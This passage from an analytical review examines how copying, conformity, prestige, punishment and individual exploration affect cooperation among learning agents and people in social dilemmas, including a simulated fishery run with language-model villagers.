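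If cooperating cost 10 points instead of 20, each player would gain 2 points by cooperating, whatever the others did. But the defectors in any group would still earn 10 points more than the cooperators, so a payoff-biased copier, which compares its rewards with those of others, could learn to defect at its own expense. A reinforcement learner compares its own rewards from different actions, so with enough experience it would learn to cooperate. Something similar may happen in Guo and colleagues' open orchard, where an agent that strips patches reduces both its own later harvest and everyone else's. If stripping patches hurts the others more, the agent that does it will look like the one to copy.

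Noise made payoff comparisons less reliable in van den Berg and colleagues' experiment, but not enough to protect cooperation. With a standard deviation of 20 points on each payoff, a cooperator would appear to earn more than a defector in about 24% of single comparisons. Participants who looked at success were most likely to switch when someone who made the opposite choice had earned much more. They switched to cooperation as readily as to defection in such cases, but defectors had the higher payoff more often.

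Contributions can also fall without copying. In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) point out that experiments have typically shown people both their own payoffs and their groupmates' decisions, so cooperation could decline because conditional cooperators are disappointed in the others or because confused players are learning how the payoffs work. Their experiment with 616 participants in Switzerland separated the two kinds of information and found that learning about payoffs was more important. This is compatible with the 2017 result that cooperation was lowest when people could observe successful players, but it suggests that watching a successful free rider may lower cooperation partly by teaching people the best move, as watching an expert does in a navigation task.

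### Conformity and prestige

A novice could ignore earnings and copy the majority. Conformity in the strict sense means copying the commonest behaviour more often than its frequency alone would lead one to. Suppose an agent looks at three others and does what most of them do. If a share *x* of the population cooperates, at least two of the three are cooperators with probability 3*x*² − 2*x*³, and cooperation changes at the rate

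$$3x^2-2x^3-x = x(1-x)(2x-1).$$

This is positive when more than half the population cooperates and negative when less than half does, so conformity favours the more common behaviour regardless of its payoff.

Now let agents use this rule for a share *m* of their copying and the logit rule, with δ and *c* at 1, for the rest. The rate becomes

$$x(1-x)\left[m(2x-1)-0.462(1-m)\right].$$

If half of all copying is conformist, cooperation grows when more than 73% cooperate at the start and dies out when fewer do. If less than about 32% of copying is conformist, cooperation dies out from any starting point. Enough conformity turns a prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt, with two stable outcomes. This would help a group of experts that already forms a large majority to absorb a newcomer and resist a lone defector, but it would work against a few experts placed among defectors, because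 conformists would ignore them. Van den Berg and colleagues make the same point about models of conformity in general, in which it is extremely difficult for any rare behaviour, including cooperation, to spread.

Conformity may have a second benefit when there are several groups. It makes the members of each group alike, which preserves differences between groups, and some theorists argue that competition between groups then favours cooperative ones. Copying under the logit rule could produce this effect. With *b* at 3 and *c* at 1, a member of a fully cooperative group earns 2 and a member of a group of defectors earns nothing, so a defector that compares itself with someone in the cooperative group switches to cooperating with probability 0.88. Inside a mixed group, the same rule would lead it to keep defecting most of the time. Comparing across groups therefore reverses the effect of payoff-biased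 copying, as long as something prevents defection from spreading inside the cooperative groups.

People may not conform in the way these models require. In van den Berg and colleagues' experiment, cooperators who looked at their groupmates' decisions were more likely to keep cooperating when they saw more cooperators. Defectors who looked switched to cooperation in 35% of cases, regardless of how many cooperators they had seen. A true conformist would have responded to the majority whether cooperating or defecting. The groups that looked at decisions also settled at intermediate levels of cooperation instead of becoming uniform. Their advantage over the other groups came from paying less attention to earnings and from cooperators encouraging one another.

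Regression to the mean can also look like conformity. People who contribute unusually little in one round tend to contribute more in the next, because extreme choices are often followed by more typical ones. Burton-Chellew and colleagues found this shift toward the group average among the 288 participants who received no information between rounds and so could not have been imitating anyone. If people move toward the average after being shown it, researchers need a comparison group like this one before they can attribute the movement to conformity.

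When researchers have compared the cues, people have usually followed earnings. Burton-Chellew and D'Amico (2021), in *A preference to learn from successful rather than common behaviours*, studied 489 participants and again found that people preferred to learn from success, which worked against cooperation. Watson and colleagues, in *Social learning strategies and cooperative behaviour*, ran a social dilemma online and found that contributions fitted payoff-biased copying better than conformity or copying the prestigious. They also found some evidence that people cooperated less when they knew how much their peers were cooperating.

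Prestige is the esteem in which others hold an agent, and its effect depends on what earns esteem. *Evolution of conditional cooperation in public good games* presents a model in which agents choose role models by prestige as well as success, on the grounds that people care whether someone became successful by socially approved means. A small change to the logit rule shows when this could help. If the esteem for cooperators counts for as much as *s* units of earnings, a defector's advantage shrinks from *c* to *c* − *s*, and cooperation changes at the rate

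$$-x(1-x)\tanh\left(\frac{\delta(c-s)}{2}\right).$$

Cooperation spreads if *s* is greater than *c*. With δ and *c* at 1 and *s* at 2, it rises from 10% to 90% in 9.5 units of time, the same time it previously took to fall. If agents instead admire the rich, defectors receive the esteem, which adds to their advantage. With *s* at 1, cooperation then falls from 90% to 10% in 5.8 units of time.

In Goal Cycle, the colours reflected agents' recent rewards and were a good guide to who knew the order of the goals. In the orchard, the same colours would draw a novice's attention to whoever was picking the most apples, even if that agent was a free rider. A useful cue there would have to reflect what an agent had left for others, which is harder to display because someone has to decide how to measure it.

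### A simulated fishery with punishment and voting

Punishment can make cooperators earn more than free riders without changing how agents choose whom to copy. Gupta and colleagues combined punishment with payoff-biased copying and a vote on norms in a simulation of ten villagers who share a lake. The lake holds up to 300 fish. In each round, villagers choose how much effort to put into fishing, and each villager's catch is proportional to that effort and to the number of fish in the lake. The remaining fish then reproduce, and the population grows fastest when the lake is half full. The largest sustainable catch is therefore 45 fish per round in the rich environment, where the growth rate is 0.6, and 15 in the harsh one, where it is 0.2. That is 4.5 or 1.5 fish per villager.

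Every villager eats a fixed amount per round and starves if its savings run out. A run ends when the fish stock collapses or the first villager starves. Survival time, the main measure, is only a rough guide to cooperation because a run can be short if the villagers are either too greedy or too restrained.

Some of the simulations used rule-based villagers. Each has a level of effort, a tendency to inspect others and a preferred limit on individual catches. It copies all three from better earners by the logit rule, with small random changes. The group's norm is the median of the limits that villagers propose. A villager that finds another exceeding the norm may fine it.

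Suppose the average villager inspects one random peer half the time and fines half of the offenders it finds. An offender is then fined in about 22% of rounds, so it loses an average of 2.2 fish per round if the fine is 10 fish and 3.1 if it is 14. Overfishing attracts imitators only if the extra catch is larger than this loss. When Gupta and colleagues switched punishment off after 15 rounds, cooperation declined rapidly at both fine levels, and the stock ran down faster than in runs where punishment continued. Villagers had copied restraint while it earned more, but switched to copying overfishing once it no longer did. Restraint was therefore not stable without punishment, even after many villagers had adopted it.

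The simulation doesn't show that copying would keep punishment going. Its equations include a cost to the punisher, but the published parameters set this cost to zero. If punishing reduced the punisher's earnings, a villager that fished modestly and left the fines to others would earn more than one that imposed them, and the logit rule would lead others to copy it. Cooperation would then decline as punishment became rarer, much as it did when the researchers removed punishment.

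The best starting population depended on the lake. In the harsh environment, groups that began with altruistic villagers, which put in less effort, survived longest. In the rich environment, groups that were half altruistic and half selfish did best, while altruistic villagers sometimes fished too little to feed themselves. Gupta and colleagues attribute the success of the mixed groups to their greater variety, which gives villagers more to choose from when they copy others. According to the text, altruists punish more than selfish villagers, but the parameter list gives altruists a punishment probability of at most 10% and selfish villagers one of 40% to 50%. If the list is right, the selfish groups also had much stricter enforcement, which complicates the comparison.

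### Language-model villagers that read about their peers

Gupta and colleagues also ran the fishery with language models making the villagers' decisions. Each villager receives a description of the situation, its own strategy in words, the community's policy, and every villager's effort and total payoff. It responds with its effort, any villager to punish, a revised strategy, a proposed policy and a vote. These villagers do not follow the logit rule. They may imitate a rich neighbour, but the program does not require it. They also write their own norms, whereas Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's novice chose from a list.

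Altruistic villagers began with strategies such as "Preserve the lake for future generations", and selfish ones with strategies such as "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant". The researchers tested seven models with altruistic, mixed and selfish groups. They ran each combination of model and group ten times, for at most 50 rounds per run.

| Model | Harsh lake | Rich lake |
|---|---|---|
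| DeepSeek-R1 | Survived longer from altruistic starts | Often reached 50 rounds, especially from selfish starts |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o | Survived longer from altruistic starts | Levelled off near 30 rounds from any start |
| Smaller models | Collapsed early from any start | Often survived longer from selfish starts; altruists sometimes starved |

Some of these patterns are much better supported than others. In the rich environment, DeepSeek-R1 survived significantly longer than every other model. In the harsh one, only GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B differed significantly from each other. The effect of the starting attitude varied significantly between models in the harsh environment (P = 0.012), which fits the contrast between larger and smaller models. It did not vary significantly in the rich environment (P = 0.449), so the claim that selfish starts helped some models more than others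 there is weak. All the models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones might behave differently.

The villagers' policies help explain DeepSeek-R1's lead. In the published examples from the rich lake, both DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o began by recommending maximum effort. DeepSeek-R1's villagers had cut their target to 0.6 by round 10 and cautiously raised it to between 0.6 and 0.65 after round 40. GPT-4o's villagers recommended at most 0.9 in round 10 and 0.8 in round 20, and came down to 0.6 only by round 30. In these examples, GPT-4o's villagers seem to have learned more slowly and overfished for longer, although Gupta and colleagues describe GPT-4o's targets as essentially unchanged and its outlook as conservative.

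To find out what sustained the villages, the researchers removed the information about peers, the vote, or both, using DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B. They report an average of 20.98 rounds as the baseline. The sample sizes in their statistical tests indicate that this average covers all four conditions, so the figure for the complete system can be derived from it.

| What the villagers had | Average survival, in rounds |
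|---|---|
| Neither peer information nor a vote | 16.2 |
| Peer information only | 17.6 |
| Vote only | 27.1 |
| Both | about 23.0 (calculated) |

Seeing what others did and earned helped villages last little more than one round longer when there was no vote, and seems to have shortened their survival by about four rounds when there was one. Gupta and colleagues suggest that villagers imitate short-term winners, especially when they start out selfish, and that this brings back the instability that a shared policy had reduced. Their agents did not have to copy anyone, so the result is consistent with the logit model but does not test it.

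The benefit of voting also depended heavily on the model. With only the vote, GPT-4o's villages lasted 16.7 rounds on average, while those of the other two models lasted 32.3. Selfish starts did surprisingly well in this condition, lasting 38.2 rounds, which implies about 21.5 for the altruistic and mixed starts. A run ends when a single villager starves, so selfish villagers may have done well because they avoided hunger while the policy limited their fishing. The result doesn't show that they had become more willing to give up fish for the others.

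## Copying compared with individual exploration

Information about peers did little to help the simulated fishing villages survive, so copying is not obviously better than individual exploration. Which works better may also depend on whether one measures how fast agents learn, how much they cooperate, or whether their cooperation lasts.

Agents often learn skills faster by copying than by exploring alone. Price and Boutilier's novice learned a maze in about a tenth of the steps needed by a learner without an expert, and solo learners in Goal Cycle never got past the first goal. But in a social dilemma, an agent that learns faster may discover sooner that defecting earns more reward. Most of the evidence below concerns cooperation, and the agents being copied are ordinary learners, not experts. A tournament of learning strategies and a study of successive generations of agents measure skill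 rather than cooperation.

### Cooperation without copying

Geng and colleagues worked out when cooperation is stable among reinforcement learners that never copy one another. They used the donation game, in which cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by *c* and raises its partner's by *b*. In the repeated version, each agent remembers both players' last moves. In one stable outcome, both agents play win-stay, lose-shift, cooperating if they made the same move in the previous round and defecting otherwise.

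With *b* at 5 and *c* at 1, two such agents earn 4 each per round. If one of them defects once, it earns 5. Both then defect and earn nothing, and after that both cooperate again. The defector gains 1 and loses 4 a round later, so defecting lowers its discounted return if the discount factor γ exceeds one quarter. The general condition is γ > *c*/(*b* − *c*).

The same reasoning applies when a defection affects the next round through something other than a partner's memory. The table gives the conditions, with thresholds calculated from the values used in Geng and colleagues' simulations.

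| What links one round to the next | Cooperation is stable if | With the simulated values |
|---|---|---|
| The same partner, who remembers the last round | γ > *c*/(*b* − *c*) | γ above 0.25 |
| A reputation that the next partner sees with probability *q* | γ*q* > *c*/*b* | γ above 0.22 when *q* is 0.9 |
| A shared environment that lowers the benefit from *b*<sub>A</sub> to *b*<sub>B</sub> after any defection | γ > *c*/(*b*<sub>A</sub> − *b*<sub>B</sub>) | γ above 0.33 when the benefit falls from 5 to 2 |
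| A shared environment used by a group of *k* | *k* < *r*<sub>A</sub> + γ(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>) | groups of up to 4 |

In the last row, the group multiplies its contributions by *r*<sub>A</sub> in a healthy environment, or by the smaller *r*<sub>B</sub> in a degraded one, and shares the result equally. The chance of degradation equals the fraction of members that defect, so each member of a larger group has less influence on whether the environment degrades. The condition also requires γ(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>) to be at least 1.

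The two shared environments are the most like the orchard. An agent that defects in them damages a resource it will need itself, so cooperation does not depend on retaliation. This means unconditional cooperation can be stable, which it never is in the repeated donation game.

These are strong results about stability, because the learners keep optimising their own rewards, but the results depend on the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that defects against win-stay, lose-shift gains 2 and loses 2 a round later, so the strategy cannot deter defection at any discount factor below 1. It also does poorly against an agent that always defects, because it returns to cooperation after every round of mutual defection, which lets the defector exploit it every other round. With *b* at 5 and *c* at 1, the defector averages 2.5 per round, less than the 4 it could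 earn by cooperating, while the agent playing win-stay, lose-shift averages −0.5.

A stable outcome is useful only if learners can reach it. In the simulations, agents began with estimates that favoured defection and explored at random, less often as time went on. With γ at 0.999, they moved from defection to win-stay, lose-shift in the repeated game, and from defection to cooperation in the games with reputations and with a two-player shared environment.

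Noise can speed up this process. Each learner updates its estimates from a batch of recent interactions, and smaller batches make those estimates noisier. Geng and colleagues tested this in a stag hunt where two stag hunters get 4 each and two hare hunters get 1 each. If the agents choose differently, the hare hunter gets 2 and the stag hunter gets 0. In their approximation for rare exploration, each extra interaction in the batch makes learners about 1.9 times slower to abandon hare. Learners are much less likely to abandon stag, so they spend most of their time cooperating. This applies when stag has the higher average payoff against a partner that acts at random, as it does here (2 for stag, 1.5 for hare) but not in the stag hunt used earlier (2 for stag, 3 for hare).

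In their review, Zheng and colleagues also emphasise memory and concern for the future. In the two-player study described earlier, learners that changed their estimates slowly but gave future rewards little weight still cooperated, but less. Learners that paid little attention to past experience mostly defected. Near the boundaries between these outcomes, one player sometimes earned much more than the other, so a high average reward does not guarantee that both benefit.

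### Fixed partners and changing partners

Individual learners may do better if they keep meeting new partners. McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2021), in *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*, simulated 1,000 agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each agent had four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. After an encounter, which lasted 10,000 rounds on average, the agent adjusted these probabilities slightly in whatever direction would have raised its own payoff against that partner.

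Among agents that did not copy others, most pairs that stayed together throughout ended in defection, and the average payoff settled slightly above 1. When such agents met random partners, the average first fell and then rose to 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation.

The recovery depended on a few agents whose initial strategies happened to reward cooperation and punish defection. Most agents drifted towards defection early on because their partners gave them no reason to cooperate. Once defection was common, the reciprocating agents gained by becoming more cooperative and somewhat more forgiving, and the defectors that met them gained by cooperating. The reciprocating agents had the same effect as tit-for-tat experts, although nobody had chosen them for that purpose. When pairs were fixed, defectors that weren't paired with a reciprocating agent never met one.

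Starting strategies therefore matter a great deal. If every agent began by always defecting, changing partners would not help. Two agents that begin by cooperating unconditionally learn to defect, while two that begin with tit for tat continue to cooperate, even though both pairs behave the same way at first. Learning rates can matter too, as they did in Wolfe and Plotkin's simulation.

Changing partners also has disadvantages. McAvoy and colleagues tested a game in which two players do best if one gets its preferred outcome and the other gives way. Fixed pairs soon settled who would give way, but randomly matched agents had trouble doing so.

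In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) found that having more possible partners made cooperation less likely. They placed 32 Q-learners with neural networks on a graph and set the benefit of cooperation at five times its cost. Each agent played single rounds with randomly chosen neighbours and saw only what the current neighbour had done in its previous interaction. In graphs where each pair of agents had the same probability of being connected, most runs ended in complete mutual defection once that probability exceeded 0.2, which gives an agent about six neighbours.

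The length of the encounters probably explains the difference. McAvoy and colleagues' agents played thousands of rounds with a partner before updating, so a partner's retaliation affected the payoff they learned from. Son and colleagues' agents might not meet the same neighbour again for some time, and its strategy could have changed by then. A larger choice of partners can help agents find one that reciprocates, but it can also keep them from experiencing the consequences of defecting.

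The distance between agents in the network also influenced the results. In another set of graphs, agents had four neighbours on average, but the researchers rewired some links to create shortcuts. Mutual defection stayed below 60% when the average path between two agents was longer than 3.5 links, and exceeded 90% in some graphs where it was shorter than 3. Son and colleagues suggest that defection spreads faster through shorter paths. The copying rule that requires *b*/*c* to exceed *k* evidently cannot predict what Q-learners will do, because with a benefit-to-cost ratio of 5 and four neighbours each, it would favour cooperation in a large network.

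Information about partners can also help or hinder cooperation. When agents could choose their partners from the whole population, mutual cooperation became common whether they saw the partner's last one, five or ten moves. When they saw the partner's identity as well as its last move, mutual cooperation fell below 30%. It rose above 50% again when they saw the identity and the last five or ten moves. According to Son and colleagues, identities help a defector more than its victims. A defector only has to learn which agent to exploit, while a cooperator that many agents choose as a partner has to learn to retaliate against each exploiter separately. With a longer history, agents rely less on identity and more on what their partners have done.

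### Copiers and explorers in the same game

These studies show what explorers can achieve but don't compare them with copiers in the same conditions. One study that Zheng and colleagues review makes this comparison in a public-goods game on a lattice. Each of *n* players contributes one unit or nothing, and the game multiplies the total by *r* and shares it equally. A contributor gets back *r*/*n* of its unit, so a selfish player in a single round contributes nothing if *r* is less than *n*.

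Some players copied their neighbours by the logit rule. Others were Q-learners that could see whether cooperators or defectors were more common around them. The Q-learners began to cooperate at a substantially lower *r*/*n* than the copying players did, and at an even lower *r*/*n* when players could also opt out of the game. Cooperation was strongest when Q-learners retained past experience and gave weight to future rewards.

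This is direct evidence that individual exploration can support cooperation where copying does not. But the two groups differed in more than their learning method. The Q-learners could respond to their neighbours' actions and take later rewards into account, while the copiers only compared current earnings. The logit rule was also the least favourable to cooperation of the three copying rules compared earlier.

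In other games, the two methods lead to similar results. McAvoy and colleagues point out that Nowak and Sigmund saw much the same sequence in a population where successful strategies spread by copying. Random strategies gave way to constant defection, then to tit for tat, and finally to a version that sometimes forgives defection. The average payoff also fell and then rose, as it did among the selfish learners. The choice between copying and exploring may matter less when agents can use strategies that reciprocate than when they can only cooperate or defect unconditionally.

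### Exploration among copiers

*Interdependence between individual and social learning shapes cooperation with asymmetric exploration* (Hou, She and colleagues, 2025) combines copying and individual exploration in one model. It uses the network game described earlier, in which an agent with *k* neighbours, *n* of them cooperators, earns *bn* − *ck* if it cooperates and *bn* if it defects. At each step, one randomly chosen agent either copies a neighbour's strategy, with a slight preference for neighbours that earn more, or explores.

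An exploring agent switches to the opposite strategy for μ steps, while its neighbours continue to update their own strategies. It then compares its payoff during the trial with its payoff beforehand and switches back unless it earned more. In one version of the model it considers only the payoff at the end of the trial, and in another it averages all the payoffs.

Suppose *b* is 5, *c* is 1 and *k* is 4, and a defector has one cooperating neighbour. The defector earns 5. If it starts to cooperate, its payoff immediately falls to 5 − 4 = 1, so a short trial will fail. But if another neighbour begins to cooperate during the trial, the agent earns 10 − 4 = 6 and keeps cooperating. In general, the number of cooperating neighbours must rise by more than *ck*/*b* for the trial to succeed.

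Trying defection has the opposite effect. A cooperator with two cooperating neighbours earns 6, and its payoff rises to 10 when it defects. If one of those neighbours then copies it, its payoff drops to 5 and it goes back to cooperating. A long trial gives the neighbours time to copy the explorer, which makes cooperation worthwhile. If they never copied anyone, trying cooperation would usually only lower the explorer's payoff by *ck*.

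This feedback may depend on neighbours paying little attention to earnings. Hou and colleagues focus on cases where earnings only slightly influence copying. In these cases, a neighbour that copies someone chooses the explorer about one time in four, even while the explorer is earning less. Neighbours that strongly preferred high earners would be less likely to copy a cooperator early in its trial, when its earnings are low.

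The trial length μ is the number of single-agent updates across the whole population. In a population of 1,000, the explorer's four neighbours would make only two updates between them, on average, in a 500-step trial. The explorer would also have about a 39% chance of being chosen again during the trial, which would interrupt it.

With short trials, cooperation nearly disappeared. Longer trials lowered the benefit-to-cost ratio at which cooperation could evolve, but at best the ratio came close to *k*, the threshold for copying alone. Raising the probability of exploration made cooperation harder. A population that explored at a constant rate was therefore no better at cooperating than one that only copied.

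The result changed when agents explored mainly while they were earning little. With *k* at 4 and μ at 500, the threshold fell below *k*/2, so a benefit slightly more than twice the cost could be enough instead of one more than four times the cost. Agents with low earnings tend to have few cooperating neighbours, so their exploration breaks up clusters of defectors more often than clusters of cooperators. Short trials still left the threshold above *k*. (The printed formula makes exploration more likely when more neighbours cooperate, which contradicts the explanation in the text and is probably a mistake.)

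The threshold marks the point where cooperators outnumber defectors on average, not where nearly everyone cooperates. Even with trials of 500 steps, more exploration reduced average cooperation, although it hardly affected the threshold. With trials of 100 steps, it made both worse. The averages come from the second half of long simulations in which agents kept copying and exploring, so they measure cooperation under continued learning. The model does not cover what happens when a committed defector enters.

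Hou and colleagues also compare their model with two experiments on people in networks, both with a benefit-to-cost ratio above *k*. In one, when players switched to an action that none of their neighbours had chosen, it was more often defection, and cooperation fell below 30%. In the other, it was more often cooperation, and fixed networks helped to sustain cooperation. The model can produce either pattern, depending on its settings. This shows that exploration need not be random noise, but because the model can fit opposite results, it is little help in predicting a new experiment.

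### What people learn from their own payoffs

The 616 participants in Burton-Chellew and Guérin's public-goods game played in groups of four for nine rounds. They could contribute up to 20 units per round, and each unit returned 0.4 units to every member of the group, including the contributor. After each round, participants learned their own earnings, their groupmates' contributions, both, or neither, depending on their group.

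Contributions fell from 49% to 18% of the available units among participants who saw only their own earnings, an estimated decline of 3.6 percentage points per round. Among those who saw only contributions, they fell from 47% to 29%, or an estimated 1.9 points per round. Seeing contributions alone did not produce a significantly faster decline than seeing nothing, but seeing earnings as well did, even though participants could have calculated their earnings from the contributions.

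The likely reason is that many participants did not understand the game at first. Before it began, 82% contributed something in a round played with computers, which chose at random and could not benefit from a contribution. In a second test after the game, the improvement was greatest among participants who had seen their earnings, because they had learned from their own results that contributing costs money.

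Individual exploration helped people learn the selfish move faster and left the groups with less cooperation. This does not settle how individual exploration compares with payoff-biased copying, because participants never saw their groupmates' earnings.

How much people copy is also uncertain. Zheng and colleagues cite an experiment in which imitation accounted for about 62% of strategic choices, but they note that people often respond to what others do rather than what they earn. *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* suggests that copying and individual exploration overlap. It finds that ordinary learning from rewards can explain important parts of how people decide whom to copy, so a learner may discover by trial and error that some people are worth copying.

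### Why copying alone may not help a population

If copying saves effort, one might expect a population to do better as more of its members copy. Rogers' paradox, named after the anthropologist Alan Rogers, shows why this need not happen. Suppose the correct behaviour is worth 1, and an explorer always finds it at a cost of 0.3, so that it earns 0.7. A copier pays nothing and copies a random member of the previous generation. In each generation there is a 10% chance that the environment changes and all existing behaviour becomes wrong. If a share *p* of the population are copiers, a copier's long-run chance of being correct is

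$$\frac{0.9(1-p)}{1-0.9p}.$$

The first copier earns 0.9 on average, so copying spreads. When half the population copies, copiers earn 0.82. At 80% they earn only 0.64, because many copy other copiers whose information is out of date. The population settles at about 74% copiers, where copiers and individual explorers both earn 0.7, the same as everyone earned when nobody copied.

According to *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West*, researchers initially saw copiers as parasites on the information that explorers produce, but later models have identified conditions under which copying benefits the whole population. One way to escape the paradox is for each agent to use both methods. Every agent could copy first, check whether the copied behaviour works without losing any payoff, and explore only if it does not. If copying fails 10% of the time, exploration reduces each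 agent's average payoff by 0.03, to 0.97.

An agent that mixes copying with individual exploration would not preserve cooperation in a one-round social dilemma. It would judge a copied behaviour by its own reward, and defection would give it a higher reward than cooperation. The mixture improves skill because the agents all benefit from finding the same correct answer.

In *Why Copy Others?*, Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2010) investigated the best balance between copying and individual learning with a computer tournament of learning strategies in a changing environment. Strategies that relied heavily on copying were remarkably successful, even when copying took no less effort than learning alone. The winning strategy copied almost exclusively and gave less weight to older information. Most theory at the time had predicted that the winners would mix copying with individual learning.

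Copying did well in the tournament because agents often performed the best behaviour they knew, which filtered out worse ones before anyone copied them. Suppose payoffs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An agent that tries a behaviour at random earns 0.5 on average. If it copies an agent that knows three behaviours and performs the best of them, it earns 0.75 on average. A population still needs exploration, because some agents have to find the good behaviours before others can copy them.

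### Improving on the previous generation

In the experiment described earlier, each generation trained from scratch. Cook and colleagues also ran experiments in which the generations shared one trained network with fixed weights, so each agent could learn about a new environment only by storing information in its memory. The experts were competent at the task, and all the tasks measured skill.

During training, an agent had several attempts at the same task and could sometimes see an expert with access to the full state of the environment. The probability of seeing the expert fell steadily from 1 on the first attempt to 0 on the last. With five attempts, the probabilities would be 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. The agent therefore had to do the task alone by the last attempt, which also made it a useful demonstrator for the next generation.

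The researchers also corrupted some of the expert's information, which gave agents an incentive to copy selectively and explore when the demonstration was poor. An agent that trained with a perfect expert would have had no reason to look for anything better, so no generation could have surpassed the one before.

In the test, the best agent of the previous generation took the expert's place and repeated what it had learned by its last attempt. The tasks included memorising a sequence of digits, finding a sequence of goals and planning a short route between cities. Performance improved over the generations, and in each task the later generations did better than an agent that had the same total experience in a single lifetime.

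Part of this success came from how the researchers chose the demonstrator. They picked the agent that had earned the most on its last attempt, so the next generation did not have to work out whom to watch. In the orchard, the same rule could select the most successful free rider, and each generation might then become better than the last at stripping patches.

### The evidence by measure

The studies that directly compare copying with exploring measure either skill or the level of cooperation. None compares how quickly copiers and explorers reach cooperation, or tests both groups after an expert leaves or a committed defector enters.

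| Study | Speed of learning | Level of cooperation | Stability | Direct comparison of copying and exploring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geng and colleagues | Smaller batches help learners leave defection sooner | Explorers can reach cooperation from defection | Conditions for cooperation under continued learning | None |
| McAvoy and colleagues | Learning time per agent stays finite in very large populations | Average payoff of 3 with random partners, slightly above 1 in fixed pairs | Cooperation lasts under continued learning, but depends on starting strategies | None, only a resemblance to earlier work on copying |
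| Son and colleagues | Longer histories can delay cooperation | More neighbours and shorter paths increase defection | Not tested separately | None |
| Lattice study reviewed by Zheng and colleagues | Not reported | Q-learners cooperate at a lower *r*/*n* than copiers | Not reported | Yes, for level |
| Hou and colleagues | Not compared | Constant exploration makes cooperation harder, while exploring at low earnings can make it easier | Average level measured under continued learning | Yes, for level |
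| Burton-Chellew and Guérin | Contributions fall faster when people see their own earnings | 18% in the last round with own earnings, 29% with others' contributions | Decline over nine rounds | Partial, because it varied information and not the learning method |
| Rendell and colleagues | Not reported separately | Not tested | Not tested | Yes, for skill |
| Cook and colleagues | Better performance from the same total experience | Not tested | Not tested | Generations compared with a single lifetime, for skill |
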